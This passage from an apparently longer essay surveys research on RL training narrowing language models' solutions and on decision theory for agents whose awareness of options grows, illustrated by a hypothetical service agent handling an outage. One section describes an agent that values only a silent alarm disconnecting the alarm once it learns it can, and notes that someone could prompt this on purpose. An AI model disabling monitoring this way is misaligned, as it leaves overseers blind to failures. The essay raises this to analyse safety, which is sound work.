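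For example, suppose the base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.05. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 17.5% and its pass@64 is about 98%. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared base and trained models problem by problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the check. For the models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for each mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 for each of the other problems. They drew 256 attempts per problem from OLMo, which they tested only on mathematics.

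| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

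Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL lost 3.6 for each one it gained, partly because its base model had solved 2,563 problems and failed on only 841. The rates are much closer than the counts, since training lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. The unsolved problems were also presumably harder.

Chance also moves problems between the columns. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, then in a test of that many attempts there is a 23% chance that only the base model solves it and the same chance that only the trained model does. This affects gains and losses equally, so it doesn't explain why losses exceed gains. Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to reasoning written by two other models. On the lost problems, the trained model assigned this reasoning a lower probability than the base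 model did, which suggests that the losses are at least partly real.

Training made many solutions much easier to find. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and its base model solved 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL had a higher success rate than its base model with one attempt (28% against 4%) but a lower one with 1,024 (30% against 40%).

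A model can also vary its wording more while giving less varied answers. Wu and colleagues measured both with entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out. Over 32 attempts at each mathematics problem, ProRL's entropy per word fragment rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The service agent's 20 candidates could similarly look quite different yet all be ways of restarting.

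### How training can lose a rare solution

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to "boundary" problems. The base model solves these in less than 10% of single attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256 attempts, so its success rate per attempt is between about 0.2% and 10%.

GRPO, a common training method, draws a group of attempts at a problem and scores each one by comparing its reward with the group's average. In Zhou's experiments, each group has eight attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.01, all eight fail in 0.99⁸, or 92%, of groups. The attempts in such a group all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model more likely to use its usual approaches, and the rare solution may become too unlikely to be found before training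 has reinforced it.

Zhou's remedy, *base anchoring*, first runs the unchanged base model eight times on each problem. If at least one attempt succeeds, training proceeds as usual. If all fail, training instead penalises the model for departing from the base model's probabilities on that problem. Zhou tested this on olympiad-level mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

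| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

Under GRPO, pass@256 fell by only 0.8 points overall, about as much as it varies between runs. On boundary problems, however, it fell by 39 points with ordinary GRPO and rose by about 2 with anchoring. The size of this effect is uncertain because Zhou's counts are inconsistent, with an average of 654 lost boundary problems per run but only 201 lost problems of all kinds.

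In one further run, Zhou dropped the protected problems from training. Pass@256 was then 70.5%, so most of the benefit seems to come from actively holding the model to its old probabilities. But anchoring cannot add solutions that the base model lacks, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO on problems the base model could not solve.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder to solve. In Liu's model, a policy is a set of probabilities over strategies, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ grows with training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

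The theorem assumes *exclusive specialisation*: each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of problems. If training makes one strategy more probable, it must make another less probable, and the problems that only the other strategy can solve become harder. A second assumption, *fine coverage*, is that the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success rate is below the base model's pass@1. Training then makes these problems even harder, so the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some large k.

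Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of failure. Restarting fixes nine of them, and only a rollback fixes the tenth. If the agent restarts with probability 0.7 and rolls back with probability 0.3, its pass@1 is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and its pass@20 is almost 100%. If training changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, pass@1 rises to 89% but pass@20 falls to 92%, because there is now an 82% chance that none of 20 attempts at the tenth kind of failure uses a rollback.

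But the agent in this example chooses without looking at the failure. An agent that could recognise the tenth kind could roll back then and restart otherwise, and its pass@1 would be 100%. Liu's model excludes this because it applies the same probabilities to every problem. Liu also proves that if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, no problem would become harder. A real language model lies between these two cases, since it uses the same parameters for all problems but can tell many of them apart.

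The theorem can also fail when specialisation is weaker. Even if each strategy is the best on some problem, a good all-round strategy may be able to take over another's probability without making any problem harder to solve. Liu's model also fixes the strategies and their success rates in advance, so training cannot invent a strategy or improve one. The conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can do therefore follows largely from this setup. Liu checked the results on simulated examples and on Zhou's published figures, but did not train a language model.

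### Training that reaches new solutions

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review evidence for both sides. On the optimistic side, they report that models trained with ProRL reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not, mostly on tasks where the base model did badly. ProRL trains for longer than usual, limits how far the model can move from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference. They also describe a method that gives extra reward to correct but unlikely answers, which improved theorem proving when the model had multiple attempts.

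Wu and colleagues' results partly support the claim about ProRL. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL outperformed its base model up to the largest number of attempts they tried. Overall, though, both versions lost the ability to solve more problems than they gained. Longer training can therefore help a model find new solutions on some tasks while making it lose old ones on others.

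Checking only final answers may also favour base models. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that Wu and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. Tu and colleagues report that trained models often show larger gains when an attempt counts only if its reasoning is also valid. This matters for planning too, because a lucky answer doesn't show that the model can produce a sound plan.

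Training on examples can also increase the number of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, using either imitation of worked solutions or reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, imitation maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On one test, reinforcement learning solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for imitation, but with 256 attempts imitation solved 67%, compared with 55% for reinforcement learning.

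No experiment of this kind can show that a model could never produce a solution. After 8,192 failures, the probability of success per attempt could still be as high as about 0.0004, at 95% confidence. An agent that draws 20 candidates would almost never find such a solution, and a trained model will often be the better choice even if its base model would do better with thousands of attempts. In Zhou's experiment, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was still about ten points ahead of the base model at 16 attempts. The counts of solved problems from Wu and colleagues and from Zhou come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

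### Whether an unproposed option is a case of unawareness

The service agent can entertain the idea of a rollback, so it is aware of one in the weakest of Elliott's senses, though it did not attend to that option. One might object that, in this weak sense, a language model is aware of everything it could put into words. As Wu and colleagues note, such a model normally gives some positive probability to every finite text that its rules allow. These texts include the commands for a rollback and a message to the owner, but also every useful plan that nobody has thought of.

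However, an agent may be able to produce a text without representing the option it describes. A program that generates random characters could output the right commands without representing what they do or what they are worth. A better test seems to be whether the agent, if someone mentioned the option, could work out its likely results and compare them with those of a restart. If so, it already had what it needed to represent the option. The agent could do this for a rollback but not for a missing option, which would first require it to learn a new distinction.

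The way the agent draws its candidates may reduce some of the positive probabilities to zero. Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most probable next words until their probabilities add up to a set level, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. Suppose the first word of the plan determines which action the agent takes, and the model gives a probability of 0.60 to restarting, 0.30 to patching, 0.09 to freeing disk space and 0.01 to rolling back. The first three add up to 0.99, so the sampler discards rolling back. No candidate drawn from that input will then include a rollback, however many the agent draws, although the agent would understand the option immediately if an engineer suggested it.

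## How beliefs and preferences should change when new options appear

Once an engineer suggests a rollback, the service agent has a third option to compare with restarting and patching. It has to judge how likely a rollback is to work, and thinking about rollbacks may also change its opinion of the other two options. Decision theorists disagree about how much an agent's old beliefs should constrain its new ones.

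### Why conditioning is not enough

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and hold that people should learn by *conditioning*. After learning E, the new probability of any proposition X is the old probability of X and E, divided by the old probability of E. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of someone who thinks their friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If they learn that she is not a conservative, they should divide the other two probabilities by 5/12, which raises liberal to 3/5 and centrist to 2/5.

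Now suppose they learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist. The formula requires an old probability for "Jan is a leftist", and they have none. Treating it as zero would not help, because conditioning on an event with probability zero means dividing by zero, and conditioning on anything else leaves the probability at zero. The three old possibilities also had a total probability of one, which conditioning can never reduce, so it cannot give a fourth possibility any probability.

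### A state for every combination of results

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) builds the set of possible states from the acts and consequences that an agent knows about. A state is any assignment of one consequence to each act, so m acts and n consequences give nᵐ states.

Suppose the service agent knows two acts, RESTART and PATCH, and two consequences, success and failure. There are then 2² = 4 states, and the agent gives them these probabilities.

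| State | RESTART | PATCH | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | works | 0.4 |
| 2 | works | fails | 0.3 |
| 3 | fails | works | 0.2 |
| 4 | fails | fails | 0.1 |

RESTART works with probability 0.7 and PATCH with probability 0.6, so the agent restarts.

A new act makes the states more detailed. If the agent learns about ROLL BACK, every state must also specify whether a rollback works. Each of the four old states splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. Karni and Vierø's example of a new act is the nuclear chain reaction. People already knew about electricity and explosions, but they discovered a new way of producing them.

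Discovering a new consequence adds states instead of splitting existing ones. Suppose the agent discovers that an act can delete the payment records. With two acts and now three consequences, there are 3² = 9 states. Four are the old states, and in the other five at least one act deletes the records. Columbus was in this position when he reached America, because he could not have considered finding an unknown continent.

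Karni and Vierø also discuss new *links* between acts and consequences that the agent already knew. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water, but the doctors, who knew about the disease, did not think the bowls could spread it. After discovering such a link, the agent assigns positive probability to states it had considered impossible, but its list of states stays the same. The discovery therefore corrects a false belief more than it removes unawareness.

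### Reverse Bayesianism

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities after any of the three kinds of discovery. If one old state was twice as likely as another, it remains twice as likely.

Karni and Vierø derive this from a condition on preferences. Suppose one ticket pays in state 2 and another pays in state 3. The agent's old probabilities make it indifferent between them if the second prize is worth 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 times as much as the first. The agent then discovers new states, in each of which the two tickets pay the same amount. Karni and Vierø require that the agent still be indifferent, because the tickets differ only in the old states. State 2 must therefore still be 1.5 times as likely as state 3.

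When the agent learns about ROLL BACK, each of the four old states splits into a pair of new ones, one where a rollback works and one where it fails. The pairs must keep the old ratios and together cover every possibility, so their total probabilities stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule does not determine how to divide each total within its pair. For example, the 0.4 for state 1 could become 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.05 and 0.35.

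When the agent learns that records can be deleted, it has to move some probability from the old states to the new ones. If it gives the five new states a total of 0.2, it multiplies the probability of each old state by 0.8, which keeps their proportions the same.

| | PATCH works | PATCH fails | PATCH deletes records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RESTART works** | 0.32 | 0.24 | new |
| **RESTART fails** | 0.16 | 0.08 | new |
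| **RESTART deletes records** | new | new | new |

But the rule does not determine the figure of 0.2 or how to divide it among the five new states, and the division can change what the agent should do. If all of it goes to the state in which RESTART works and PATCH deletes the records, RESTART works with probability 0.76 and PATCH with probability 0.48. If all of it goes to the state in which PATCH works and RESTART deletes the records, PATCH works with probability 0.68 and never deletes anything, while RESTART works with probability 0.56 and deletes the records with probability 0.2. The agent should then switch to patching, even though the probabilities of the old states have kept the same ratios to one another.

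Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, since conditioning does not determine which probabilities to start with. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an agent that has just discovered an option still needs a way to set these probabilities.

### Act independence

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, fill part of the gap by assuming *act independence*, meaning that the result of one act gives no information about the result of another. The agent then needs to know only how likely each act is to have each newly discovered result, and can calculate the rest.

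The probabilities used so far do not satisfy this assumption. If the two acts were independent, both would work with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but state 1, in which both work, has probability 0.4. No rearrangement of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among the states would satisfy it. If RESTART and PATCH are independent and still work with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the four states have probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12.

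Suppose the agent learns that a rollback works with probability 0.6. Under act independence, it has the same 60% chance of working in each old state, so state 1 splits into one state where the rollback works (probability 0.252) and one where it fails (0.168). If the agent tries a rollback after a failed restart, act independence implies that the rollback still has a 60% chance of working. Reverse Bayesianism alone allows any chance from 0 to 100%, because a rollback could work in none or all of the cases in which a restart fails.

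For each act, let α be the probability that it produces the new consequence. An old state's probability is multiplied by 1 − α for each act. A new state's probability is the product of one factor per act. The factor is α if the act produces the new consequence, and otherwise 1 − α times the old probability of the act's result. If RESTART deletes the records with probability 0.05 and PATCH with probability 0.2, the nine states get these probabilities.

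| | PATCH works | PATCH fails | PATCH deletes records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RESTART works** | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.133 |
| **RESTART fails** | 0.137 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
| **RESTART deletes records** | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The top right figure, for example, is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.2. The five new states now total 0.24, and the old states keep their ratios.

Chakravarty and colleagues apply the method to a regulator who sets safety standards for a company's activities. The independence assumption is plausible if those activities are physically separate. It is much less plausible for the payment service, because all three acts are responses to the same fault. If last night's code change caused the failure, a patch and a rollback are both likely to work, but if the network is down, neither will. An agent that assumed independence would therefore overestimate the chance that a rollback would work after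 a patch had failed.

### New possibilities that bear on old ones

Reverse Bayesianism assumes that a discovery has no bearing on which of the old possibilities is more likely. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it often does, and that a rational person should then violate reverse Bayesianism.

In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not thought of. This new possibility makes an affair less likely compared with their simply being warm friends, even though you had already considered both of those explanations.

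This is an expansion, since you had not considered the party at all. Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of refinement, in which old possibilities only become more detailed. You are going to a cinema without knowing whether the film is a thriller or a comedy, or whether it is in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language may be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

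For example, suppose you first thought a film was equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. You now think its language is easy with probability 0.8, and that 70% of films with easy language are thrillers, compared with 40% of other films. The probability that it is a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the ratio of the probability of a thriller to that of a comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.8.

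A defender of the rule could say that you merely reasoned badly at first, because you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the genre. A defender could also say that the propositions have changed, so "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party. This would save the rule, but the rule would then offer little guidance in ordinary cases, where people think they are considering the same proposition before and after.

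Another defence of the rule divides the change into two steps. First you become aware of the new possibility and keep the ratios between your old probabilities, and then you revise your probabilities in light of it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, since you receive no new information between the steps. The defence also makes the rule less useful for planning, because the rule would then apply only to intermediate beliefs that the agent might never act on.

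The objection applies to the service agent. Thinking of a rollback may remind it that someone changed the code last night, which makes a software fault more likely and so favours PATCH over RESTART. If an engineer suggested the rollback, the agent should also consider why she did. An agent that kept the old ratios would ignore both the code change and the engineer's reasons.

### Which possibilities the rule protects

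Pettigrew reports a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying in a flat with a friend, Bob, and hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to the singer being Bob. Since Bob is a tenant, you also give 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise that the flat may have another tenant.

If the rule covers all three propositions, "landlord" and "Bob" must remain equally likely, and so must "landlord" and "tenant". "Bob" and "tenant" are therefore equally likely too. But the singer is a tenant if either Bob or the other tenant is singing, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, which is absurd.

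The example refutes versions of the rule that treat "tenant" as a basic proposition alongside "Bob". Karni and Vierø's own rule applies only to the most detailed possibilities the agent had, here the landlord and Bob. It allows a probability of 1/3 each for the landlord, Bob and the other tenant.

Pettigrew therefore gives a counterexample to this version as well. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give probability 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you may reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, as you would have done if you had known about them from the start. "Liberal" is then twice as likely as "conservative", though you first considered the two equally likely.

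This holds only if the original probabilities were assigned by counting positions. One might object that the two kinds of liberal are subdivisions of one position and should share its probability. Pettigrew answers that, in politics at least, it is not clear that the usual levels of classification should determine how likely a position is. He seems right about an agent that knows nothing else. But if the agent has learned from a hundred repairs how often patches work, finding out that there are three kinds of patch gives it no reason to change its estimate.

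### Arguments for conditioning applied to new possibilities

Pettigrew also examines what six arguments for conditioning imply about awareness growth. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for new possibilities.

In two of the arguments, the best plan for updating is the one with the highest expected value. Calculating that value requires knowing which plan for the future each possible world would trigger. But someone who has not thought of a possibility has no probabilities for worlds in which they come to think of it, so these arguments do not constrain their new beliefs.

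Two more require that a person's present probabilities be an average of those they might adopt later, since otherwise someone could offer them bets, now and later, that together would be sure to lose them money. This requirement rules out very little. Suppose you now give probability 1/2 to Jan being on the left. You could plan to lower this to 5/12 if you learn of two kinds of left-wing view, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn of two kinds of right-wing view. The plan is bizarre, but it meets the requirement because the two figures average 1/2.

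The last two arguments judge the new beliefs by the expected value that the old beliefs assign to them. They imply that every old probability should stay the same after a refinement, but they again imply nothing about expansions, because the old possibilities did not cover everything.

Pettigrew concludes that the strict rule for refinements applies only while the old probabilities still have authority. Several sets of probabilities may be rational on the same evidence, and a person relies on one of them mainly because it is how they already see the world. A new possibility can make them reconsider, though usually only some of their beliefs. For example, learning that there are leftists may make you rethink your beliefs about Jan but not your memory of what you ate for breakfast.

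A betting example shows why some change is unavoidable after an expansion. Suppose you assign a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You will then pay £1 for a bet on each position that returns £3 if it is correct. If you buy all three bets, you break even if Jan holds any of these positions, but lose all £3 if she is a leftist. Once you know there are leftists, you should no longer accept all three bets at those prices.

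Pettigrew thinks there is no rule for when an agent should give up its old probabilities, though people tend to do so when they realise that they would have started with different ones had they known more. If that is correct, working out an agent's new beliefs requires knowing both its old beliefs and which of them it will reconsider.

### Whether all awareness growth is refinement

According to all these proposals, ordinary Bayesianism cannot represent expansion. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that every growth in awareness is a refinement. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, having never heard of short stories. She says that this person's beliefs also include a *catch-all*, "something other than a novel or poems". When they learn about short stories, the catch-all splits into "short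 stories" and "something else still". The old possibilities already covered short stories, so the set of possibilities never has to expand.

The usual objection is that nobody can give the catch-all a sensible probability without knowing what it contains. De Canson replies that one can have good evidence about a possibility without being able to describe it. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that nobody has thought of the true theory yet. Conversely, someone may know what novels and poems are but have no idea which a friend would choose.

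She adds that orthodox Bayesians already require the catch-all, so it is not a device for coping with future discoveries. They require anyone who has a probability for a proposition to have one for its negation, and "neither a novel nor poems" is the negation of "a novel or poems". Elliott's argument about negation leads to a similar conclusion.

If the service agent had kept 0.2 for "something else happens", its four ordinary states would already have had probabilities of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Learning about deleted records would then only divide the 0.2, and ordinary conditioning could handle any evidence that followed. In the earlier example, the agent gave its four states a total probability of one, which de Canson's argument implies it should not have done. Her argument shows that orthodox Bayesians can represent an agent whose awareness grows, but she treats finding rules for that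 growth as a separate task. The agent therefore still lacks a rule for how much of the 0.2 to assign to deleted records and how much to keep for results still unknown.

### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

In its original form, reverse Bayesianism also assumes that every state the agent thought possible remains possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, drop this assumption. In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of competing next month and will otherwise compete next year, so taking the drug looks better.

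He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, so he can't compete next month and may never compete again. The discovery adds a consequence, never competing again, and rules out the state that made the drug attractive. His preference reverses because he will now compete next year or never if he takes the drug, while he will certainly compete next year without it.

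The revised rule preserves probability ratios only between states that the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. The athlete's case has only one such state, in which he competes next year whatever he does. A ratio requires two states, so the rule does not constrain his new probabilities.

The change could also happen in two steps, with the athlete first adding the new consequence and only later realising that he can't compete next month. If he had to decide in between, he might still take the drug. Karni and colleagues propose an experiment to find out whether people make the change in one step or two. The experimenter would measure the odds people give to each state immediately after a discovery and again after a delay. If the probability of an old state fell to zero only at the second measurement, the change happened in two steps.

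When someone discovers a possibility's parts, Karni and Vierø's rule requires the parts to add up to the same total as before. Ahn and Ergin discuss experiments in which listing a possibility's parts changed people's judgements, but these bear on the rule only indirectly. The car mechanics in the experiments already knew about the parts, so their answers do not show how people respond to a real discovery.

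### Commitments made before a discovery

An agent may commit itself before it becomes aware of something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* for *updateless* agents. Such an agent chooses a policy using the probabilities it has at the start, and keeps to it even when a later observation makes another action look better. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant, because the first to commit can gain an advantage over the others.

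Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either dares (drives on) or swerves. Alice's opponent moves first but can perfectly predict her response. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the opponent foresees that daring would cause a crash and swerves, so she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing the opponent dare, the opponent dares and she gets −1. She therefore does better by committing to dare.

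Some opponents may be "crazy" and dare whatever Alice does. Let p be the probability that Alice faces one. Always daring is then worth −10p, since she crashes only if the opponent is crazy. A policy of swerving whenever the opponent dares is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent will then dare. Swerving is better if p is greater than 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She commits to daring, and the idea occurs to her only after her opponent dares anyway. A *closed-minded* agent would ignore the discovery and crash. An *open-minded* agent would ask what probability it should have given to crazy opponents at the start if it had thought of them. It would then follow the policy that would have been best, among those consistent with what it has already done.

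If Alice decides that p should have been 1/2, always daring would have been worth −5, so she gives up her commitment and swerves. If she decides that p should have been 1/20, always daring would have been worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps her commitment. She then crashes, since only a crazy opponent would dare against someone committed to daring. She accepts the crash because she judges the policy from the starting point, when the chance of a crash was only 1/20.

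An agent should therefore revise any commitment it would not have made from the same starting point if it had been as aware then as it is now. Which commitments these are depends heavily on the probability it now gives to the new possibility. Reverse Bayesianism does not help Alice choose this probability, because she had put all her probability on ordinary opponents and so has no ratio to preserve.

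Open-mindedness can also leave Alice worse off. If p is above 1/10, an ordinary opponent can predict that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy opponents. The opponent therefore dares, which makes her think of them and swerve, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation and describe an alternative agent that refuses to revise a commitment when doing so would make it exploitable. That agent gets 0 against ordinary opponents and −10 against crazy ones. When p is 1/2, its expected payoff is −5, compared with −1 for the exploitable agent. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable agent, which is clearly better by Alice's own revised probabilities.

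### Whether ignorance of a harmful option makes an agent safe

An agent that has never thought of a harmful option is only partly safe with respect to it. The agent cannot choose what it does not represent, so if it has never thought of disconnecting an alarm, it will not set out to disconnect it. But it may still do so by accident, just as an agent that chooses PATCH may delete records without distinguishing the patches that delete them from those that don't.

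The argument is an even weaker reason to trust the agent later. Suppose two service agents have behaved identically for a year. One cares whether the service works, and the other cares only whether the alarm is silent. In every case so far, the alarm went silent exactly when the service recovered, so both agents valued recovery at 1 and continued failure at 0. Both therefore preferred RESTART, which works with probability 0.7, to PATCH, which works with probability 0.6.

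Both agents then learn that they can disconnect the alarm, which would leave it silent while the service is down. Neither had considered this outcome before. The first agent values it at 0 and continues to restart the service. The second values it at 1 and disconnects the alarm, because 1 is more than 0.7. No choice between restarting and patching could have revealed this difference in their values.

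Karni and Vierø's theory allows this. They prove that an agent meeting their conditions keeps its values for old consequences and for gambles among them, but those values don't determine the value of a new consequence. Both service agents could therefore follow reverse Bayesianism fully.

An agent's earlier choices are more informative when a new option leads only to consequences the agent already knew about. If it has repeatedly given up a good chance of recovery to avoid deleting records, and its values do not change, it should still dislike deletion when it learns of another way to cause it. But it might choose the new method if it underestimates the chance of deletion, because its old probabilities do not determine what it will expect from a new act.

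An agent may also change how much it values consequences it already knew about. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) discuss someone deciding whether to have a child, who expects parenthood to reveal aspects of the experience that she cannot yet describe. They propose that she defer to her better-informed future self. If she is sure that only her values will change, and only because of her greater awareness, she should now value an outcome at the probability-weighted average of the values she might later give it.

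For example, if she thinks it equally likely that she will come to value being a parent at 20 or at −10, she should value it at 5 now. An observer who inferred the 5 from her choices would still not know which of the two values she will come to hold. She can only take this average over future values she has thought of. An agent that is unaware it could disconnect the alarm has no expectation about how it would value doing so.

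A commitment made before an agent knows all its options isn't a lasting guarantee either. The service agent might have adopted a policy of restarting whenever the alarm sounds. If it were open-minded and cared only about silence, it would drop this policy on learning that it could disconnect the alarm, because it wouldn't have adopted the policy had it known. A closed-minded agent would keep restarting, but it would do so even after discovering that its restarts were deleting records.

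The safety that ignorance provides therefore depends on how long the ignorance lasts, which neither the agent nor its operators fully control. An engineer may mention the alarm's power switch for an innocent reason, or the agent may read about it in a manual. Someone who wants the alarm disconnected may also mention the switch on purpose, just as Alice's opponent used a dare to make her think of crazy drivers.

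## Searching for options one does not yet know

If the service agent suspects that its list of options is incomplete, it can search for more without waiting to learn of them from an engineer or a manual. It then has to decide how long to search for an option it cannot describe, and how much that option might be worth.

### Reasons to suspect an incomplete list

*Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) shows that players in a common type of model can never be aware of their own unawareness. Each player perceives a cut-down version of the real game and believes whatever is true throughout that version. Since she is aware of everything in it, she cannot believe that anything is missing. Fritz and Lederman's agent can believe that something is missing, but their model doesn't explain what would lead an agent to believe this.

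Grant and Quiggin argue that agents can use induction to infer that they are unaware of some possibilities. On their account, past experience supports a claim if the agent has found it true before and never found it false. An agent that has repeatedly discovered possibilities it had not considered therefore has grounds to expect more. Similarly, if every other person the agent can observe is unaware of something, the agent is probably unaware of something too.

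Grant and Quiggin give the example of a firm on sale at a price of 1. The buyer knows about a possible innovation that would raise the firm's value but has never thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower it. The owner knows about the lawsuit but not the innovation. Each expects to gain from the sale and thinks the other is overlooking something, so they trade. A buyer who reasoned inductively would wonder what she was overlooking herself. Grant and Quiggin propose that people who reason this way rule out actions that, judging by experience, are likely to have unforeseen consequences. Under that rule, neither side would trade in this example.

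Taken to an extreme, this would rule out every action. Grant and Quiggin therefore also let an agent use experience to identify "small worlds", situations in which it is reasonable to ignore unconsidered possibilities and calculate as usual. An agent that has restarted the same program 500 times without a surprise might treat the next restart this way.

An agent that suspects an action has effects it hasn't thought of often has a reason to avoid that action, but if it suspects it has overlooked possible actions, it has a reason to search for them. The induction that supports this suspicion doesn't determine how long to search, because it doesn't give a probability that something is missing.

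### A value for unknown consequences

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, supply probabilities. They add a consequence, x, to those the agent knows. It means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown consequence, many or none. With two acts and three consequences, counting x, there are again nine states, as when the service agent discovered that records could be deleted. In five of these states, at least one act leads to x, which has no description yet.

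The agent gives each state a probability and each consequence a value, including x, which stands for an unknown consequence. The value of x expresses the agent's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement. Karni and Vierø derive the probabilities and values from preferences among bets. This is awkward for x because nobody can pay out a prize that nobody can describe. They therefore let a bet promise x only in states where an unknown consequence occurs, and that consequence is the prize.

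In their main example, a patient chooses between an old medication and a new one that did better in trials but may have unknown side effects. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that she assigns these probabilities.

| | Success | Failure | Something unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medication | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| New medication | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The old medication is worth 0.7 and the new one is worth 0.75 + 0.15u, where u is the value of x. She should take the old one if u is below −1/3. She would then bet that the new medication succeeds more often than the old one, but still refuse to take it. Karni and Vierø point out that an observer could infer from these choices that she is aware of her unawareness, because they would be inconsistent if she thought success and failure were the only possible results.

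A discovery can change how much an agent thinks is left to discover. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions were left to find, and after discoveries like these the total probability that the agent assigns to the five incompletely described states should fall. The discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions, and a discovery of that kind may increase the total. Karni and Vierø's theory allows either change, and their earlier theory, reverse Bayesianism, is the special case in which the total is always zero.

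Karni and Vierø also suggest using x for relevant consequences that a person knows about but has forgotten to consider. These are closer to the rollback that the service agent didn't propose than to a new idea. But x is always a consequence of an act the agent already knows, and they leave anticipating new *acts* to future work.

### The explore action

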